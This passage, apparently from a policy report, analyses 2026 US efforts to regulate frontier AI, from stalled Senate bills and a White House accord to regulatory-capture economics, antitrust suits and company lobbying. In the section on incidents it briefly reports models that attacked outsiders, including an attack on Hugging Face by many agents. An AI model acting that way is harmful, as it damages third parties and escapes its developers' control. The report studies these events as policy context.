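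*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three Senate bills, none with a timetable for a vote. Kennedy, who had asked Altman about a "berserk wing" of the AI community in 2023, tried to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The attempt failed, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The most promising effort was a draft bill from a group that included the Republican majority leader, John Thune. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Talks on the draft had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett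 and Gold, 2026).

Altman and Amodei, who head rival companies, also took their case to the UN Security Council. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported on 23 September that both had urged world leaders to cooperate because AI could outpace people's ability to control it. An Anthropic co-founder had made much the same request at the Council's first debate on AI in 2023.

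The White House responded on 29 September, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them. Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

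The accord included part of what Amodei had asked for. It went beyond the 2023 commitments in content but had much the same legal force. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes its contents as voluntary safety standards, so a company could break its commitment without breaking the law.

### The appeals of 30 November

The companies tried again on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

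The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. In 2023 they had suggested something similar, a limit on how much AI capability grows each year.

Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a call made that day by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A week before Burnham's call, Guterres had asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Both proposals are requests to start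 negotiating. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the compact could become a reason to delay binding rules at home.

VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay with "no new laws, no real enforcement". Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and its duties for large models began a year later. The three and a half years since Altman first testified are a better measure, and Congress has done very little in that time.

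Members of Congress have since proposed binding rules. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea | Position on 4 December 2026 |
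|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | A "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in September |
| Senate draft | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | A licence before each release | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Evaluations, power to block models | Discussion draft |
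| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | The same powers, with fewer details fixed in the law | Revised bill |

The White House has also gone further than its accord. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has told frontier AI companies to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licences as formalising the administration's current approach. If they are right, the government already has some say over releases, but a president could give that up as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

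### China, growth and the power to say no

Rivalry with China, which many people blame for the lack of rules, is probably not the main obstacle. Officials did resist slowing American companies down, and in early November Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But the administration also kept audits and incident reports voluntary, even though they take up little of a company's time. If rivalry were the main obstacle, the administration should have been willing to require them. It had also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that the two governments can cooperate on safety when doing so doesn't weaken either's position.

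The makers rely on the same argument. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting exports of AI chips to China. ABC7 reported that Beijing had "hit back" at his call to curb Chinese AI. Officials who oppose strict rules can therefore quote Amodei as easily as supporters can, by citing his views on China instead of his warnings about the danger.

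The economy gives governments another reason to hesitate. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though he thought other sectors would have grown faster without the boom. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. A president who ordered a slowdown would risk a fall in the stock market within days to avoid a disaster that might never have happened. Like the rivalry with China, this economic concern explains the resistance to a slowdown better than the resistance to audits. The economic and strategic motives are also hard to tell apart, since both lead officials to want American companies to grow quickly.

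Party politics only partly explains the lack of binding rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation, and a Republican objection did block an AI safety bill from Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). But the bill that failed two weeks earlier came from Kennedy, a Republican. Hawley, another Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were jointly pressing for a vote on theirs, in what was described as a rare bipartisan moment (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

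The supporters of regulation also disagreed among themselves. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. Altman and Amodei made the same complaint about the pace of AI that month but could not agree on a bill to recommend. IBM and OpenAI had also failed to agree on one in 2023.

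Even a bill with majority support could fail, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) pointed out that members of the Congress elected in November want stricter AI rules but will have to get them past Trump. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance for lighter rules. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

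Timing also worked against binding rules. Amodei's essay came out less than eight weeks before the midterm elections. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut". The warnings had put AI on the agenda when Congress had little time left to legislate. Members also risked little by waiting, since voters told pollsters that they wanted rules but seldom ranked AI among their main concerns.

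### Makers who warned and kept building

Critics blame the companies' own behaviour. A TechRadar opinion piece of 16 September, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, noted that none of the company heads calling for a slower pace had named a model they would delay. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent. A draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, leaked around the same time, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

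By the end of November, Amodei could report that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. These sacrifices were a stronger signal than a signature, but modest for a company that many thought was in the lead. His new proposals still met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Terry was writing a day after the essay came out, so the reception may improve.

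The makers' conduct was probably not the main obstacle, because officials who opposed regulation mostly gave other reasons. Trump called the danger a hoax, and his adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies could afford. The makers' conduct did make it easier to dismiss the warnings, but an official who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to change his mind because Anthropic starts training a model six weeks late.

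### Repeating a warning

Officials may be tired of hearing the same warnings from the same people. VandeHei and Allen told readers that the appeals of 30 November should sound familiar, and Terry's headline included the word "again."

A repeated warning should carry less weight than the first, even if the listener isn't tired of hearing it. In the earlier example, a maker's first warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 5% to 34%. Having warned once, the maker will probably warn again whether or not the danger is real. If the chance of a second warning is 90% when the danger is real and 80% when it is not, the second warning raises the estimate only to about 37%. A larger rise would require something new, such as a change in what the speaker asks for. Amodei made such a change in September, when he called for a slowdown that he had thought pointless in 2023. His November essay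 was more detailed but changed his position less.

Attention, however, did not fade steadily with each warning. Amodei had already described civilisation-level damage in January, but the heads of three rival companies endorsed his September essay within days, and the White House accord followed. The later warning had more effect, so something other than the number of warnings must have made the difference.

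### What the incidents changed

The run of break-ins that summer was probably easier for officials to act on than a forecast, because a break-in has a date, a victim and a cause that investigators can look for. Officials had found forecasts hard to act on. At the New York City Council hearing on 5 October, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's position was defensible, but it gave legislators little to act on.

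The evidence from Congress is less clear. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, after the cyber incidents, legislators grew more concerned about developers losing control of their models. Yet people familiar with the talks between Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for their bill. Taken alone, that suggests one engineer's words influenced senators more than an attack on a company by hundreds of agents.

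But employees had resigned with warnings before. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". No group of senators started drafting a bill within days of his departure. By the time Coxon resigned, three large AI companies had admitted that their models had attacked outsiders. Those incidents probably made his warning credible, and his resignation gave senators an occasion to act on them. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Congress is usually away in August and would have taken up the summer's news in September anyway.

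The incidents also seem to have changed Amodei's mind, since he gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. They seem to have affected the White House too. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and within fifteen days Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to hosting the signing. But the incidents, like the warnings, did not produce a law. The ozone hole had been much harder for DuPont to dismiss than these incidents, which Amodei acknowledged were easy to dismiss because nobody had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

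The attack on Hugging Face gave states a specific event to sue over, which the extinction statement had not. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Officials responded even faster to a narrower warning. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but within days the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards. Cryptographers could check the finding, and the agency did not need a vote in Congress to respond. The agency also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to The New York Times. The two companies replied on 5 December that they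 had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

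## The charge of regulatory capture

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to require licences that OpenAI could expect to obtain, and many people in the technology industry thought that was why he asked. They accused him of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. They argued that the leading AI companies play up a remote danger so that governments will impose expensive rules, which those companies can afford to follow but start-ups and developers who give their models away cannot. The rules would then remove the competition most likely to push prices down. If they are right, the warnings only looked like statements against interest, and the officials who cited them were helping to protect the companies that issued them.

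Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs many AI start-ups, made the charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that some company heads would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors". That October, Andrew Ng, who had earlier compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

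David Sacks has made this charge most forcefully. In October 2025, when he was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

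By August 2026 Sacks was warning of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* When Amodei outlined a law on 30 November, Sacks replied that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", VandeHei and Allen report.

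The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, so all three would probably gain if small developers faced few rules. That doesn't prove them wrong, any more than OpenAI's interests prove Altman wrong.

### Why a company might want rules

Economists have long known that companies sometimes welcome regulation. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that adds a few dollars to every air ticket earns the airlines a lot of money but costs each passenger very little, so only the airlines lobby. Stigler thought industries especially valued the power to keep out newcomers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

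Stigler mostly treated an industry as a unit. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how one company can use costs against another. A company gains from raising rivals' costs when it supports a rule that burdens competitors more than itself, and it can come out ahead even though its own costs rise:

gain per sale = rise in market price − rise in own cost

Suppose a testing rule adds 1 cent to what a large AI company spends on answering a query and 5 cents to what its smaller rivals spend. If the rivals' costs push the market price up by 3 cents, the large company earns 2 cents more on each query. It loses some customers to the higher price, but it doesn't have to drive rivals out of business or sell at a loss, as it would in a price war. The strategy does depend on customers being unable to switch to a supplier the rule doesn't cover. An American rule would do little to raise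 OpenAI's prices if its customers could switch to a free Chinese model.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), added a political explanation in an article the same year. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same laws because legal shops would be closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen used this comparison in his essay, casting sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers. DuPont and the environmentalists formed a similar coalition over CFCs.

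Yandle's theory doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about drink. But it is a reason to read the details of a law closely, because Baptists and bootleggers want different things from it. For example, bootleggers want shops closed on Sunday but don't want more police.

### A $20 million rule

The details of a regulation can change who benefits from it. Suppose a law requires tests and audits that cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and would probably close or sell itself to a larger company.

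| Annual revenue | Everyone pays $20 million | Same, with companies under $500 million exempt | 0.2% of revenue, with the same exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing | Nothing |

An exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue removes the burden on the smallest company. It does nothing for the company earning $600 million, which still pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. That company may also be the greater threat to the leader, since a firm with $50 million in revenue is seldom an immediate threat to one with $20 billion. A size threshold can therefore protect start-ups and still help the biggest companies against their nearest challengers. It also creates a cliff, because a firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million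 becomes liable for the full $20 million. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by phasing the duties in or, as in the last column, by charging in proportion to revenue.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a young company can afford. OpenAI had very little revenue before ChatGPT and was spending investors' money, as many AI start-ups do.

A computing threshold applies to companies based on what they build, so a rich company with only small models is exempt, while a start-up that trains a very large one must comply. But computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold that covers only the most advanced models one year will cover many ordinary ones a few years later unless someone keeps raising it.

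### Altman's licences

Six days after Altman's testimony, he and his colleagues wrote that developers working below "a significant capability threshold" should not be subject to licences or audits. That exemption counts against the charge that he was trying to regulate start-ups out of existence.

However, he never said exactly where the threshold should be, and the effect of a licensing system depends heavily on that. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have paid for tests and audits from the start. A newcomer that reached the threshold later would have paid for them too, but it would also have needed a first licence from an agency that had only ever dealt with its competitors. Stigler's airline example shows how such an agency can keep newcomers out. Gary Marcus raised this danger at the hearing, warning that a regulator could accomplish little except keeping out the small players.

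Licensing would have been a particular problem for Meta, which released its models for download. Altman wanted the agency to be able to revoke a licence. That can be enforced when a company runs a model on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a neutrally worded licence could therefore have amounted to a ban on releasing the most capable models for download.

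### Amodei's audits, evaluators and blocked releases

Amodei has been more specific. In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, published a framework that would let the American government block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the framework would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

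The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Developers would have to test their models, publish regular risk reports, secure their systems against intruders and staff alike, and hire at least one independent evaluator. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with each repeated violation. As Amodei and his colleagues drew the boundary, a company would have to meet two conditions before any of this applied to it:

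- it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The November outline added embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait between models.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's objection that 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of what leading models now need, so the rules would burden developers of much less capable systems. He is right about how low the threshold is, but under the June framework, a start-up that trained a model with ten times that much computing would be exempt if it earned $50 million and spent $300 million on research. His objection therefore fails as long as a law keeps the framework's second condition, which depends on how much a company earns and spends on research.

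Sacks also complains that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use, and this complaint is harder to dismiss. A bank that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI and adapts a large open model might count as a frontier developer unless the law distinguishes adapting a model from training one.

| Requirement | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
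| Licences (Altman, 2023) | Newcomers to the frontier and makers of downloadable models | Companies that already have a licence |
| Audits and risk reports (Amodei, 2026) | Companies just above the size threshold | The largest companies, and exempt start-ups |
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026) | Frontier companies that have none | Anthropic, which already has them |
| A 60- to 90-day wait (Amodei, 2026) | The company improving its models fastest | Companies slightly behind it |
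| Power to block releases (Amodei, 2026) | The first company to build a dangerous model, and makers of downloadable models | Developers of less capable models |

The audits fit Sacks's description best, since much of their cost is fixed. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, and $20 million is 0.03% of that. The cost of the wait and of the power to block releases depends instead on how much a company would have earned from the delayed model, so a company in the lead would usually lose the most.

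Anthropic's support for embedded evaluators is consistent with both a commercial motive and a sincere one. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Because Anthropic had already paid for its evaluators, it would lose nothing from such a law, while every rival without them would face a new expense. Salop and Scheffman would expect this behavior from a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs, but a company that sincerely thought evaluators were necessary would do the same.

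Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. His strongest evidence from 2025 was Anthropic's support for exempting companies with revenue under $500 million from a California safety law, which he pointed out in reply to Sacks. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. Exemptions that make a law fairer to start-ups therefore leave some of that danger unregulated.

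The kind of regulator matters as well. Axios reported in July 2026 that Amodei wanted a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a release from the regulator's first day. Hassabis preferred a body modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. The AI industry would fund the new body, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

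The U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler complained about, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress abolished it in the 1980s because it protected the airlines from competition, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks whether aircraft are safe, still exists. An AI regulator limited to safety tests would give incumbents less protection than one that decided how many companies the market needed. Of the three proposals, Hassabis's looks the most exposed to capture, since the companies would pay for their own supervision.

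### Philip Morris and the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris supported federal regulation of tobacco for most of the 2000s, while the government was suing it for fraud. In June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. Its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-known brand.

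The rivals had a case. The law restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than a famous one because it has to persuade Marlboro smokers to switch. Companies also had to get the FDA's permission for new products, while most cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market. And Congress barred the agency from banning cigarettes altogether or removing all their nicotine, which protected every company's core business, especially Philip Morris's.

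Yet the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society and many other health groups had fought for the law for years. They wanted the advertising limits because advertising recruits young smokers. Philip Morris also paid the largest share of the FDA's costs, because Congress divided those costs by market share. Over the next ten years the company's market share stayed close to half, so the law seems to have protected its position without enlarging it. The share of American adults who smoked kept falling, but it had already been falling before the law, and Congress had raised the cigarette tax a few months earlier.

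Philip Morris probably supported the law out of self-interest, and some health researchers thought the law was a bad bargain for that reason. But which companies supported the law had no bearing on how deadly cigarettes were.

In the tobacco case, the second- and third-largest companies complained. If Amodei's proposals would give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, their leaders should have complained too. Instead, Altman and Hassabis supported his September essay, as did Musk. They may have shared his fears, or all four companies may benefit from slowing down together.

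### From capture to collusion

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs argue that the company heads made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when three of them publicly endorsed the fourth's proposal to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly.

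Competition normally forces each company to improve its product before a rival does. If they all agree to take longer, each can save money and keep its customers. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He needed to say so because no company will slow down if it expects to fall behind its rivals. A lawyer for the subscribers could quote the same phrase to show that the agreement protects the companies from competition.

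The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dispute the danger. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which prohibits restricting competition. They give up little by conceding this, because American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Seeking regulatory capture is therefore usually legal, but a private agreement between companies on how fast to improve a product may not be.

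The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Public support for an essay is weak evidence of one, particularly when none of the company heads had named a model they would delay.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

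Whether the companies need a waiver depends on which legal test a court would use. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Articles in Lawfare argue that uncertainty about which test applies is already discouraging companies from working together on safety, and that officials should promise to apply the rule of reason to good-faith research. A coordinated pause is the hardest case because it most resembles an ordinary agreement to restrict output.

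Two older cases help explain why antitrust lawyers are wary. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The government believed this had delayed the controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court refused to consider that argument and said that only Congress could make such an exception. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

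The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether an agreement among AI companies to slow down for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for such agreements than the argument over a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Anthropic had earlier asked for guidance, in a passage that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. The European Union's top competition official, however, said that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That could be true if customers punish unsafe companies, but customers are poorly placed to notice a danger that falls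 on everyone.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and for freedom from antitrust law at once. The two requests are compatible, since a company that wanted everyone to slow down soon would seek a private agreement while it waited for a law. But a waiver would let the companies, rather than Congress, decide what the agreement says. Amodei wrote that officials wouldn't need to take part in the conversations. If they did, and published what the companies had agreed, the waiver would be much less useful to a cartel and about as useful for safety. By the end of November, Amodei was warning that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules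 as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Motive, effect and danger

People who allege capture usually claim that the companies want rules for selfish reasons, that the rules would hurt competition, and that the danger is exaggerated. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

IBM, Meta and Nvidia did not join OpenAI's call for licences, so the claim about motive can apply only to particular companies, not to "big tech" as a whole. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sits on Microsoft's board, defended Anthropic against Sacks, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Trump asked why AI leaders would want regulation that "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", which contradicts Sacks's claim that the rules would enrich the companies. Each company's response to bills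 that would have bound it is better evidence of its motive than anything its leaders said.

Kahn grants that large companies find rules easier to follow. In San Francisco, big restaurant chains probably cope with food safety and labour laws better than family businesses do. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few diners would give up inspections to get a few more restaurants. Restaurants are an easier case than AI, because opening one doesn't take billions of dollars. The cost of computing already keeps most companies out of AI, so regulation would add to existing concentration.

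A rule can enrich incumbents and still be worth having. Suppose safety rules add $5 billion a year to what customers pay for AI, all of it goes to the leading companies, and the rules cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $10 billion a year, twice the cost, whether Amodei is sincere or cynical. If the rules cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, the expected benefit is $1 billion a year and the public should reject them. These figures are invented, but the result depends on how dangerous AI is and how well the rules work. The companies' motives matter only as a reason to check their estimates.

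A maker's warning is weaker evidence of danger if the maker secretly gains from giving it. In the earlier example, such a warning raised the estimate of danger from 5% to only 8%, instead of 34%. But learning about the gain never takes the estimate below 5%, because a warning that the maker would have given whether or not the danger was real is not evidence of safety. Proof that Altman wanted licences to protect OpenAI would not change Hinton's and Bengio's reasons or the facts of the break-in at Hugging Face. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether companies benefit from talk of existential risk as one disagreement among many, separate from the disagreements about what AI will be able to do.

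Sacks argues that the danger is overblown. In September 2026 he called the fears "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In the same article, he said developers should make sure their own technology is safe, which would leave safety to the companies he accuses of frightening the public for profit.

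## What the companies did when laws were proposed

Altman and Amodei have both asked for laws that would bind their own companies. Legislators in Europe, California, New York and Washington have proposed several such laws since 2022, and the companies' responses are better evidence of their motives than the requests are.

A company that sincerely fears its technology can be expected to support rules that bind it, even expensive ones. One seeking regulatory capture would support rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and resist changes that ease the rivals' burden. One that warns only to make an impression would favour regulation in general but oppose any bill that might pass.

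These predictions overlap, because a sincere company may oppose a badly written bill and any company might support one that costs it almost nothing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be warning for effect. If a sincere company would oppose a bill that is expensive to comply with 40% of the time, because it dislikes the details, and an insincere one would oppose it 90% of the time, then opposition raises the chance of insincerity from 50% to 69%. If the bill is cheap to comply with, and a sincere company would support it 90% of the time and an insincere one 70%, then support raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 56%.

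| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sought lighter duties (September 2022), signed the code of practice (2025) | Signed the code (2025) | Google signed the code, Meta refused, Musk's xAI signed one chapter (2025) |
| California's SB 1047 | Against (August 2024) | Asked for changes (July 2024), then leaned in favour (August 2024) | Google and Meta against, Musk for (2024) |
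| Government approval before release | For licences (May 2023), against approval (May 2025) | For a power to block releases (June 2026) | Hassabis for reviews that start as voluntary (July 2026) |
| Overriding state AI laws | For (March 2025), backed Senate talks (September 2026) | Against a ten-year ban (June 2025), wary of the Senate talks (September 2026) | Google for (March 2025) |
| California's SB 53 | Asked for other compliance to count (August 2025) | For (September 2025) | Meta and Google did not endorse it before it passed |
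| New York's RAISE Act | For the final version (December 2025) | Critical (June 2025), for the final version (December 2025) | Leading the Future, a campaign group, spent against its co-author (2026) |

### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act. Negotiators were considering whether to classify general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought extensive duties. OpenAI wrote of its main language model at the time, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). The company also described its precautions, such as releasing products with tight restrictions and expanding their features slowly.

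The paper became public three weeks after the extinction statement, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had sought changes that would reduce its regulatory burden. The text the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for", according to the International Business Times. Parliament did impose a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", a category OpenAI had encouraged, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* notes.

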